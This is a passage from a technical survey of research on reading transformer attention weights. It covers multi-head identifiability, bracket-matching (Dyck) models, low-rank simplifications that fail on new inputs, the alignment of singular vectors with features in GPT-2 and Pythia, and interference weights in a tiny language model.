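Adding position codes to freely varying content creates no such gap, because x + p can still be any vector if x can (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Equivalence in Attention*). But the token vectors in a trained language model come from a finite list. In the standard transformer of Muşat and colleagues, every first-layer input is the sum of one of 32 token vectors and one of 32 position codes, so the inputs span at most 64 of the 2,048 dimensions. The score matrix has about 4.2 million entries, but at most 64² = 4,096 combinations of them affect the first layer's scores. The rest may be left over from the initial weights,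 which is a good reason to read the table of scores instead of the matrix.

### Several heads

A layer with several heads outputs the sum of their contributions, and it is less obvious that these can be separated. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives an algorithm that recovers a single head from its outputs, but shows that different sets of weights can produce the same multi-head function. If two heads have the same score matrix, they always attend alike, so their value weights affect the output only through their sum.

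Apart from such cases, the function does separate the heads. Tran and colleagues restate a theorem from their earlier work, which says that the function determines a layer's heads, up to their order and the usual freedom in choosing their factors, if the heads have different score matrices and all factors have full rank.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, show that a single output number at the last position is enough, provided one first merges heads with equal score matrices and drops those whose combined value vector is zero. Their method feeds the layer one token q + u followed by m copies of q. Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

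Σₕ cₕrₕ/(m + rₕ), where rₕ = exp(uᵀWₕq) and cₕ = u·vₕ.

Here Wₕ and vₕ are the score matrix and value vector of head h. Each head contributes a fraction with its own rₕ, so the outputs for enough values of m determine every rₕ and cₕ. Repeating this for other choices of u and q, and matching up the heads, yields all the matrices. For 12 heads and vectors of 64 entries, the method takes 196,585 inputs of at most 25 tokens. It needs very accurate outputs. Kim and Kim construct a pair of heads to show that distinct score matrices and nonzero value vectors do not by themselves limit how much a small output error can grow.

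Morrow counted how many key and query weights are redundant. In each head, d_h² directions of change leave the score matrix the same to first order. If the head dimension d_h is the input width divided by the number of heads H, the share of weights that can matter is 1 − 1/(2H). This is half for one head, about 92% for six, and about 96% for the 12 heads in a layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. Morrow suggests that this may be one reason multi-head attention performs well. A layer with more heads stores its score matrices more efficiently, but this does not make each matrix easier to determine, since the function determines the score matrix even when half the key and query weights are redundant.

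Newer designs reduce the redundancy further. Rotary position codes leave d_h redundant directions per head instead of d_h², because each pair of coordinates can only rotate and change scale. In many models, several heads also share one set of keys. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 uses both designs. Morrow's formulas give it 1,024 redundant directions per layer, compared with about a million for 64 ordinary heads of the same size.

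A plain gradient step has no component along the redundant directions, but Morrow found that AdamW moved the weights of a small language model trained on Shakespeare substantially along them. Resetting the factors to a balanced form every 200 steps, without changing their product, left the loss about the same. The key or query weights may therefore change a lot between two checkpoints with little or no change in what the head selects.

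In the Markov-chain example of Yüksel and colleagues, two heads could divide their attention between two tokens in many ways and still give the same predictions. Attention there depends only on fixed positions, so each head's attention weights are constants, and different value weights can compensate for a different division. This is consistent with the multi-head theorems, which distinguish the heads using inputs that change each head's attention in its own way, because training on the Markov chain never supplies such inputs.

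## Balanced brackets: when parts of the model mislead

The identification theorems cover attention-only networks. Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which can compute what attention would otherwise have to, so networks with very different score matrices can solve the same task. Bracket matching is a clear example because the rules are simple and there is an obvious guess about where the network should attend.

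### The task and the expected attention

A Dyck language consists of strings of balanced brackets, possibly of several types. For example, "[()]" is balanced but "([)]" is not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and most experiments limit it. The network reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. The only closing bracket that can be valid is the one that matches the most recent unclosed bracket.

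A computer program would solve this with a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top bracket always determines the valid closing bracket. In 2021 Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that works in much the same way. Its first layer averages over all brackets so far, counting opening ones as +1 and closing ones as −1, and turns the result into a vector that encodes depth. Its second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the query's depth, which is the top of the stack. Someone who expected this attention pattern would look for a second-layer score matrix that gives high scores to pairs at equal depth.

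### A matched pair has to cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out which second-layer score matrices allow perfect predictions. "Myopic" methods examine one component at a time. The researchers assumed a minimal first layer, whose output vector at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. The second layer has one head. Layer normalization subtracts the mean entry from the head's output and rescales the result to length one. A feed-forward network then receives the normalized output and the position's own vector.

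Let e_open and e_close be the first-layer vectors of an opening bracket and its partner. Let e_q and e_r be the vectors of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The balance condition is

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W (e_q − e_r) = 0.

The score of an opening bracket minus the score of its partner must therefore be the same for every such query. This difference can be negative, and it can vary between kinds of pair.

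The condition follows because a completed pair does not affect what may come next. For the query q, a token with vector e adds exp(eᵀWe_q)Ve to the head's output, where V is the value matrix. (Softmax also divides everything by a common factor, but layer normalization removes it.) Suppose the contributions of a matched pair add up to a nonzero vector u. Inserting n of these pairs into the string adds nu, and for large n the normalized output points along u regardless of the other brackets. The model would then make the same prediction for two strings that differ only in which bracket is still open, and that prediction is wrong for at least one of them. Wen and colleagues took this idea from the pumping lemma, a classical tool for proving what simple grammars cannot do.

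A network that is right at every length must therefore have u = 0. Apart from the mean entries that layer normalization removes, Ve_open and Ve_close have to point in opposite directions, with

score of e_open − score of e_close = log(|Ve_close| / |Ve_open|).

The right-hand side does not contain the query, so the left-hand side cannot depend on it either. The argument assumes that no bracket's value vector becomes zero after normalization.

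For example, suppose a pair's opening and closing brackets score 2 and 1 for one query, and 5 and 4 for another. The difference is 1 both times, so the pair cancels for both queries if the closing bracket's value vector is −2.72 times the opening bracket's. If the second query's scores were 5 and 2 instead, each pair would leave 148.4 − 20.1 = 128.3 times the opening bracket's value vector, and the error would grow with every pair.

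Conversely, if the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, any score matrix that satisfies the condition can be part of a perfect solution, given suitable value weights and a six-layer feed-forward network.

That leaves a lot of freedom. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, the keys can be 16 kinds of bracket or a starting token, and 6 kinds of closing bracket matter as queries. If each kind has its own independent vector, W can produce any table of these 102 scores. The balance condition imposes 8 × 5 = 40 equations, which leaves 62 degrees of freedom. Softmax shifts account for 6 of these, and the other 56 change the attention pattern without preventing perfect predictions. The condition does not restrict opening brackets as queries at all, because an opening bracket is itself the top of the stack and the network can read it from the position's own vector.

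### Perfect predictions with a zero score matrix

If W is zero, both sides of the balance condition are zero, so it always holds. Wen and colleagues used this to construct a two-layer transformer that attends uniformly in both layers, has no position codes and predicts correctly at every length. In experiments, models with all attention scores fixed at zero reached more than 99% accuracy.

With uniform attention, the two value vectors in a pair of brackets have to be exact opposites to cancel. In the string "[ ( { }", the curly brackets cancel. The attention layer passes on the whole stack of open brackets as a sum, with the square bracket at depth 1 and the round bracket at depth 2 each along its own direction. The last token is at depth 2, so the feed-forward network picks out the round bracket at the top of the stack and allows ")" as the only closing bracket.

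The first layer of this construction computes the depth by counting brackets, using the starting token as a fixed reference. Without that token, "(" and "((" would give the same result, because an average over opening brackets does not depend on how many there are.

The zero matrix means that this head prefers no bracket to any other, but the network still takes nesting into account and still needs the head. Here the value weights and the feed-forward network do the difficult part of the task.

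### Why one matrix is not enough

Wen and colleagues also proved that a single weight matrix of any kind can be uninformative. They consider a transformer with L layers whose weight matrices have no singular value above 1, and a wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights between −1 and 1. With high probability, the wider transformer can be made to closely approximate the original by setting some of its weights to zero. The approximation needs only half of the wider transformer's layers. After pruning, the other half, which can be at any depth, pass on their input almost unchanged.

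Suppose someone plans to inspect one particular matrix of the large network. The pruning can place that matrix in a pass-through layer, so it can be identical in two pruned networks that compute completely different functions.

This theorem shows that no single matrix is guaranteed to be informative, but it gives no reason to think that a typical trained matrix is uninformative. It concerns networks that someone has pruned for this purpose, with four times the necessary depth and a modified form of layer normalization. The two networks also need to agree on only one matrix, so inspecting several together might easily tell them apart. Even comparing the layer's input with its output would show that the layer does almost nothing.

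### Which solutions training finds

To test whether training produces unusual solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head and a width of 50 on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. Every model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on new strings of the same kind, but most attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns varied with the random initialization and the position codes. In models with a fixed minimal first layer, they also varied with the learning rate and the choice of first-layer vectors.

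Wen and colleagues measured the variation as the sum of squared differences between two models' attention patterns on the same string, averaged over 40 initializations.

| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position codes | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position codes | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, one vector per type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

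The standard models' attention patterns differ from one another almost as much as random patterns do. But half of the 16 brackets in the test string are opening brackets, and a network does not need attention for those queries. Some of the variation may therefore come from attention that does not affect the predictions.

The models with a minimal first layer are weak evidence about which attention patterns training tends to produce, because they often cannot attend in a stack-like way. In the string "( ) (", the first and third brackets have the same type and depth, so a minimal first layer gives them identical vectors. Every query then gives them equal attention, although only the third is still open. Picking the most recent one requires information about position. The standard models do not have this restriction, so their patterns are better evidence.

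Attention that looks meaningful can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and it reached over 96% accuracy. In one layer, the head attended to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The network could copy the strings through its skip connections, without that head.

More recent experiments found stack-like attention much more consistently. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. At closing brackets, the second layer of the width-64 models put about 98% or more of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with 1.3% for uniform attention.

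Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the network needs this attention. In models trained on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and depth 18, they blocked the one connection to the top of the stack. Accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection. The test shows that these networks did not learn to attend uniformly, although in principle they could have.

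The number of bracket types may explain why the two groups of experiments disagree. The balanced construction gives each combination of type and depth its own direction. Two types and depth 4 take 8 directions, which fit easily into a width of 50. Twenty types and depth 10 take 200, but the models of Sharma and colleagues had widths of only 16, 32 and 64. A construction that needs fewer directions may exist, but in a narrow network with many types, fetching a single bracket is probably easier than fetching the whole stack. Training both kinds of network on the same data while varying the number of types would test this explanation.

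Even in the setting with 20 types, training does not always produce the same solution. In one extra training run by Sharma and colleagues, the model reached similar accuracy with its specialized attention in the first layer instead of the second. Someone who looked only at the second layer's scores in that run would have missed the specialized attention.

### A low-rank simplification that fails on new strings

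The networks with stack-like attention seem well suited to a low-rank reading because the second layer needs only depth and position. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how reliable such a reading is. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and a width of 32, again on 20 bracket types and depths of up to 10. They then simplified the second layer's keys and queries and compared the predictions before and after.

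To simplify the key and query vectors, Friedman and colleagues collected them from 1,000 training strings, stacked them in one table and computed its singular value decomposition. They then recomputed the attention using only the first few singular directions. Plots of these directions looked much like Yao and colleagues' construction. A vector's direction encoded depth, its length encoded position, and another component showed whether the depth was odd or even.

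The test strings came in three kinds. Some had the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types. Others had new arrangements, and the rest were more deeply nested than the training strings. The table also includes a different simplification, one-hot attention, which gives all of a query's attention to its highest-scoring key.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
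|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | 100% | almost always the same predictions | close match |
| New arrangements | nearly 100% | clearly different predictions | close match |
| Greater depth | about 75% | clearly different predictions | slightly more accurate than the original |

Four of the 32 dimensions seem to be enough on familiar arrangements, but the simplified model does not generalize the way the original does. Clustering the keys and queries instead of projecting them gave similar results.

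When the simplified model made errors on new arrangements, it usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. The projection kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the precision with which the original model separates depth 4 from depth 6. With eight dimensions, the simplified model made errors much like the original's at shallow depths but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeds.

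A toy version shows how a small component can decide the outcome. Suppose keys and queries contain a parity component of 3 or −3 and a one-hot code of length one for ten equally common depths. A key at the query's own depth scores 9 + 1 = 10, a key two levels away scores 9, and a key one level away scores −9. Parity accounts for over 90% of the variance, so a one-dimensional summary keeps parity and little else. The key at the query's own depth and the key two levels away then have equal scores. This makes no difference in a short string with only one candidate of the right parity, but in a longer string the model has lost the information it needs to choose between candidates.

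The failure also occurs on ordinary inputs. The strings with familiar arrangements were at most 30 tokens long, much shorter than typical training strings, because long arrangements almost never repeat. Friedman and colleagues also drew new strings from the training distribution. Nearly all had new arrangements, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new arrangements. The near-perfect agreement therefore held only for short, easy strings, and an ordinary held-out sample would have revealed the problem.

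### What carries over to learned weights

Friedman and colleagues decomposed activations, the vectors that a network computes on particular inputs, and not the score matrix. If P is the projection onto the directions they kept, their simplified head has the score matrix

W_KᵀPW_Q.

This matrix has low rank, but it is generally not the best low-rank approximation of W = W_KᵀW_Q. The sample determines P, so the method can discard a direction that training strings rarely use, even if W responds to it strongly. The deeper test strings may depend on such directions.

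Truncating W itself does not have this bias. If the first discarded singular value is σ, no score can change by more than σ|z||z'| for any pair of inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. When activations are truncated instead, a small remainder on the sample does not guarantee such a limit on other inputs. A limit of this kind can still be too loose to guarantee the right answer, as in the number-ranking models of Gross and colleagues.

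The same W can be factored into query and key weights in many ways, and the choice also affects the simplified model. If the query weights are 10 times larger and the key weights 10 times smaller, most of the variation in the table of keys and queries comes from the queries, so the table's leading singular directions change. In practice, weight decay limits this effect by keeping the two factors at similar sizes.

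The size of a component is still a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer had to do the same kind of classification for each. Yet the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before, and the complicated one for about 5%. Training on the complicated property first narrowed the gap, so part of the gap came only from the order of learning. Similarly, a small singular value in a score matrix may belong to a distinction that the network learned late and needs only occasionally.

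Truncating a matrix is less risky when the discarded singular values are close to zero, as in the one-group classifier, than when a few components are kept because they account for most of a sample. As with the number-ranking models, the best test of a truncated matrix is a close decision between keys. For brackets, that means testing long strings with many candidates of the same parity.

### When the simplified model does better

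One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction on the deepest strings. It keeps the score matrix's ranking of the keys but ignores the gaps between their scores. On these strings, the original model sometimes ranks the correct bracket first and still answers wrongly, because the other brackets together receive too much attention. The simplified model gives the other brackets no attention, so it gets some of these cases right.

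A reader who checked only which key has the highest score would therefore expect the network to handle depth better than it does. To predict such failures from the weights, the reader also has to compare the score gaps with the number of competing keys. If the correct key scores 3 above each of its competitors, for instance, it gets 67% of the attention when there are 10 competitors but only 17% when there are 100.

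This simplification does not depend on any data, so a better sample could not remove the mismatch. It had also matched the original closely on new arrangements, but that did not guarantee a match on other kinds of new input.

### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on transformers with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the number of dimensions in the 64-dimensional keys and queries of one head at a time, then counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases where the original model was right. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because names and layout in real code also help identify the right bracket.

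The largest effect came from a single head, whose attention pattern suggested that it was an induction head. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier in the function, cutting this head to 16 dimensions left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java but only 61% in the other languages. This difference fits the full-rank matching block that Muşat and colleagues found, since a few singular directions cannot preserve every distinction between tokens, even if they preserve the ones that matter most often in Java.

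The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. On SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model must translate into actions, the simplified heads matched the originals when a familiar kind of command contained a new verb, but they were slightly less faithful on longer commands. Low-rank simplifications do not always fail on new inputs, and the risk seems greatest where a head must pick out one exact match.

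### Reading the weights together

Wen and colleagues object to explanations based on one head or one matrix alone. They state that their results do not contradict work that explains a whole circuit in a particular model. The balance condition shows what reading the parts together can achieve, since anyone who has the first-layer vectors and W can check it without running the network.

To do so, one computes the table of scores between all first-layer vectors and subtracts each closing bracket's row from its partner's row. Each row of differences should be constant across the columns for closing brackets that leave something open. The table of differences then has rank at most one, even if the score table has high rank and looks disordered. Softmax shifts cancel in the subtraction. As a further check, the constant in each row must equal the logarithm of the ratio of the lengths of the two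 brackets' value vectors.

In a trained model the differences will not be exactly constant. Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version for models trained on strings of length N, in which a matched pair may leave a remainder of order 1/N relative to the rest of the output. With two bracket types, depth 4 and the probabilities used in the experiments, this result applies only if the squared error against the true next-bracket probabilities is below about 10⁻⁴⁰. No trained network comes near that, so the evidence for real models has to come from experiments.

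Wen and colleagues tested models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Among models with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on these strings. Adding a penalty to the training loss reduced the violations and improved accuracy. For each training string, the penalty grew with the squared difference between the model's outputs with and without a block of completed pairs in front. The degree of violation, which depends on both weights and embeddings, thus helped predict how the models would behave on much longer inputs, while the appearance of the attention pattern did not.

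Reading all the weights together can also recover a complete algorithm. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) converted small trained transformers into short programs. Their method multiplies the weights together to produce tables that compare tokens and positions, then removes whatever has little effect on the predictions. They count a conversion as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

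For strings with one bracket type and a maximum depth of 4, the resulting program attends uniformly. It then allows another opening bracket while the depth is below 4, a closing bracket while the depth is above zero, and the end of the string when the depth is zero. None of these rules could have been read from the attention scores alone. In models for depths 2 and 12, the head weighted opening and closing brackets differently, but later parts of the network can correct for this. These cases are easier than those of Sharma and colleagues, because with one bracket type a network only has to count.

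Huang and colleagues recovered programs mainly from networks that also worked on inputs longer than those seen in training. Among the formal languages, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 where a network generalized in this way and for none of the 3 where no network did. A network that fails on longer strings may have no short description to find. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that small transformers learned bracket strings of limited depth well but generalized poorly to longer ones. With one bracket type and unlimited depth, only one of 27 configurations generalized to length 256, and only in one of five training runs. That configuration had no position codes and began each string with a starting token, as in the uniform-attention construction of Wen and colleagues.

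The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the question that Friedman and colleagues raised as still open for newer methods, which replace parts of a language model with easier-to-read substitutes. A substitute may reproduce the outputs through a different mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends testing explanations on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. Such inputs are easy to make for bracket matching. Inserting completed pairs into a string leaves the correct answer unchanged but moves the top of the stack further away and adds competing keys, so a reading that relied on short distances or few candidates will predict the wrong attention.

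## Language models: do singular directions of attention heads match features?

In bracket matching, researchers know which bracket the network needs, so they can check a reading of the weights against the right answer. They can't do this for a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows in advance which groups of inputs matter. Instead, they look for features, which are directions in the model's vectors that each represent some property of a token, such as being a colour word or a repeated name.

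If the method for reading small models carries over to language models, features of keys should align with the left singular vectors of a head's score matrix, and features of queries with the right ones. Language models would then be much easier to read. In GPT-2 small, for example, input vectors have 768 entries, but each head's score matrix has only 64 pairs of singular vectors, so a reader would have 64 candidate pairs of features to examine for each head.

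### Channels between heads

The idea grew out of research on how heads pass information to one another. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier experiments had found the heads involved. Four "inhibition heads" respond to the repeated name and write a signal into the last position's vector. A later "mover head" uses that signal in its query, attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

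Merullo and colleagues asked whether the weights alone reveal this connection. They used a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed,

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where W₁ determines what the earlier head writes, W₂ is the later head's score matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For whole heads the result was mostly noise. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

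Splitting W₁ into its 64 rank-one components and scoring each one separately made the score much clearer, because scoring the whole head dilutes the effect of any single component. If the components are equally large and one scores five times as high as the rest, the whole head's score rises by only 17%. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average.

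Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head typically narrowed the gap between the mover head's attention to the two names by 7 to 14%, but it made little difference for one of the four heads. When Merullo and colleagues instead kept only one component in each inhibition head, the gap fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-matching components, and to 0.04 with the components that had the largest singular values. The size of a singular value was therefore a poor guide to which component mattered here.

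The method did not work for induction heads. No component of the previous-token head that they tested stood out in its connection to an induction head's keys. This fits the full-rank matching block that Muşat and colleagues found.

The weights also gave little information about what a connection does. Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that write to the mover head's queries and found head 8.3 (layer 8, head 3, counting from zero). To guess its function, they had to run the model on text, where the head often attended to plausible continuations. When they added the head's output direction to the model's vectors, the effect on the mover head was inconsistent.

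In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) then used the singular vectors of attention heads to trace connections in the same task. They found that the signals between heads often occupied only a few singular directions. Neither study explained why a singular vector should match a feature.

### When alignment should occur

Franco and colleagues studied this question in 2026. They trained a toy model in which a head responds to one pair of features, and a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions. The larger version had 20 pairs of interest, with target scores from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores.

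Several features can align with singular vectors only if the features are nearly orthogonal too. In the toy model, the features become nearly orthogonal during training. The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the features from the token vector, and overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. In a run with four pairs, the highest-scoring pair aligned first, and the features of the next pair then moved away from it.

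A theorem gives the exact form of the matrix for one pair. Let y be the key feature and x the query feature. Let Σ_K be the sum of ffᵀ over all key features f, and define Σ_Q in the same way for queries. The best score matrix is

W = α (Σ_K⁻¹y)(Σ_Q⁻¹x)ᵀ.

Its singular vectors point exactly along y and x if the features are isotropic, meaning that they cover all directions equally and Σ_K and Σ_Q are multiples of the identity matrix. Otherwise the other features tilt the singular vectors away from y and x. For example, if Σ_Q has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and x = (1, 1)/√2, then the right singular vector is proportional to (1/4, 1) and its alignment with x is only 0.86. Multiplying this vector by Σ_Q recovers the direction of x, but that requires knowing the other features.

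The theorem explains less than it seems to, because its proof assumes that the target attention already comes from a matrix of this form. The proof shows that every other matrix has a higher loss, but not that training on text produces such targets or that gradient descent reaches the solution.

A further theorem covers nearly isotropic features. For N features in D dimensions, their deviation from isotropy is the largest singular value of (D/N)Σ − I. If keys and queries deviate equally, the theorem gives a useful limit on the tilt only when the deviation is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the deviation in GPT-2 using 24,576 directions per layer from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions. The estimates ranged from 10 to 55, so the guarantee does not apply to GPT-2.

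Singular vectors may still align with features beyond the theorem's limit, because that limit is loose. Franco and colleagues stretched the toy model's features along a random direction until the deviation reached GPT-2's range, then trained only the head. The average alignment stayed above 0.75. But they compared each feature with all ten singular vectors and kept the best match, so even a random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.6. They also stretched the features along only one direction, while real features may be uneven in many.

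A head can also have more pairs of interest than dimensions. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs, the strongest pairs each had their own singular vector and the weakest shared the last one. A reader could interpret most of the singular vectors, but the last would mix several features, and the head itself could fail to distinguish them.

### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

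Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Franco and colleagues tested for alignment indirectly. The singular value decomposition splits each attention score into 64 terms of the form σₖ(uₖ·z)(vₖ·z'). If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and those features align with singular vectors, only a few terms should be large. Franco and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other keys before computing the terms. This removes any constant added to every key's score, which would not change the softmax output.

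They examined Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small with public checkpoints from throughout training. On a sentence with a repeated name, they decomposed the scores of 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. In many of these heads, a few terms came to dominate as training went on. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative score. A small number was also enough for most heads in GPT-2 over 128 such sentences.

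These counts are weak evidence on their own because they include only as many of the largest terms as it takes to reach the total, and the remaining terms can be large if they cancel. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, and their total were one of its standard deviations above zero, the largest four or five terms would typically be enough to reach that total.

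A control experiment by Franco and colleagues is more convincing. When they rotated Pythia's singular vectors at random but left the singular values unchanged, the concentration in a few terms disappeared, so it depends on the directions and not only on the spread of singular values. Some of the largest terms came from the smallest singular values, which can happen when a token's vector has a large component along one of those directions. Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values could therefore discard the ones that determined where the head attended.

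The experiment supports the idea that singular directions align with features, but it does not identify any feature. The heads came from a known circuit, and the decomposition needed activations from actual sentences. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions shared by many features rather than a single feature.

### Layer 1, head 5 of GPT-2

Head 5 of layer 1 in GPT-2 small (the second layer, since counting starts from zero) can be read in more detail because its input is simple. On word lists, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green", but a word does not attend to other copies of itself. If the text contains no other word of the same kind, the head attends to the marker at the beginning.

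In ablations, replacing the position codes or the first attention layer's output with an average has almost no effect on this behaviour, at least on shuffled lists of words from a few categories. The behaviour does depend on the token vectors and the first feed-forward layer. One can therefore describe the input for token t by a single vector eₜ, the token's own vector plus what the first feed-forward layer adds to it. Computing eₛᵀWeₜ for every pair of tokens s and t gives a score table like the one for the number-ranking models.

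The table has blocks of high scores for related words and low scores along the diagonal. For "red", the top keys include "Green", "Blue" and "Yellow", but not "Red" or "RED". Clustering 3,000 common English tokens produces recognizable groups of words.

To see how a head can favour related words but not identical ones, split the matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

W = (W + Wᵀ)/2 + (W − Wᵀ)/2.

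The antisymmetric part adds nothing to a token's score with itself. If the symmetric part has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors pᵢ, that score is

eₜᵀWeₜ = Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ·eₜ)².

Negative eigenvalues lower a word's score with itself. For example, suppose all animal words share a component of length 2 along a direction with eigenvalue 1, and each word also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to those of other words, with eigenvalue −3. The score between "cat" and "dog" is then 2 × 2 = 4, while the score of "cat" with itself is only 4 − 3 = 1. If colour words have no component along the animal direction, the score between "cat" and "red" is 0.

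The symmetric part of this head's matrix alone reproduces both the blocks and the low diagonal. Shrinking its negative eigenvalues or reversing their sign raises the diagonal and keeps the related words together. This supports the explanation of the table, but recomputing the table does not test how the edited head would behave in the running model.

Negative eigenvalues alone would prove little. If W has rank 64 and its input vectors have 768 entries, its symmetric part generally has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, even when the weights are random. The alignment of the token vectors with the corresponding eigenvectors is what matters. In a singular value decomposition of a symmetric matrix, a negative eigenvalue appears as a pair of left and right singular vectors pointing in opposite directions, so someone who looked only at the left vector could mistake suppression for attraction.

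| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Describe what the head attends to | attention patterns on text |
| Find which earlier components matter | ablations on word lists |
| Compute and cluster the token–token table | weights, once the relevant inputs are known |
| Split the matrix and find its eigenvalues | weights alone |
| Test the role of the negative eigenvalues | edited weights and a recomputed table |

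So the weights explain how the head separates related words from identical ones, but determining which inputs to put in the table required activations. The explanation describes the head using groups of words and the signs of the eigenvalues. It doesn't assign a meaning to any single eigenvector or list features aligned with singular directions.

### Large entries without a mechanism

A table of scores between tokens or features can contain large entries that play no useful part in the model. These entries, called interference weights, arise because a model represents far more tokens and features than its vectors have dimensions. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, a typical cosine between two directions is about 0.06, but the largest cosine between one direction and any other is usually about 0.23. An accidental connection can therefore be stronger than a useful one. Training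 puts little pressure on the model to remove it if the two tokens or features rarely occur together.

In 2026, Anthropic researchers tested whether they could identify these connections by their effect on the loss (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread). Their model was a one-layer transformer with 256-entry vectors, 4,096 tokens and four attention heads. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a more readable substitute and multiplied out the weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned the 2.9 million original parameters into about 331 million connections. About 105 million of these are entries in the four heads' score tables.

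In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, "E" should follow "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" to the outputs favours "utions", as if completing a word like "institutions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this connection changes a prediction, the prediction gets worse. The connection persists because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it.

The researchers measured two things for each connection. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative value. For a connection of size w to output j, the effectiveness is

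½ w² · average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the strength of the input and pⱼ the probability of the output. Take s = 1. A connection of size 5 to an output with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000125. A connection of size 1 to an output with probability 0.1 has 0.045, which is 3,600 times as much.

For a score table, there are more ways for a large entry to be irrelevant. Suppose the key at position k receives attention A, and w is the entry's contribution to its score. Removing the entry changes the head's output by

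A(1 − e^(−w)) / (1 − A(1 − e^(−w))) · (v̄ − vₖ),

where vₖ is what the head would pass on from that key alone and v̄ is what it passes on now. If the key receives only 0.1% of the attention, removing a positive entry can change the output by no more than about 0.1% of that difference, however large the entry is. If the key carries the same information as the average, the change is zero. And if the two tokens never appear in the same text, the entry is never used.

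Negative entries need more care, because they may be the reason a key receives so little attention. Removing an entry of −5 from a key with 0.1% of the attention would raise its share to about 13%. The suppressed diagonal in GPT-2's head 1.5 could matter in this way, even though the plots show no attention there.

Across the whole model, large connections were not reliably helpful. The largest weights were useful and easy to interpret for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for one that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, they favoured Arabic script, which made no sense. Entries in the attention tables generally had smaller effects than direct connections to the outputs, and the large ones were also helpful in some cases and not in others.

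Sorting by effectiveness worked better. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In the middle range, though, helpful and harmful connections were mixed, and only their effect on the loss could distinguish them.

Measuring that effect takes a lot of computation. The researchers used a billion tokens to estimate it for a random sample of 7,765 connections. About 48% lowered the loss on average, 13% had no effect, and the remaining 39% or so raised it, although many of the individual effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Removing the connections that raise the loss would therefore still leave tens of millions to interpret. The researchers suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description.

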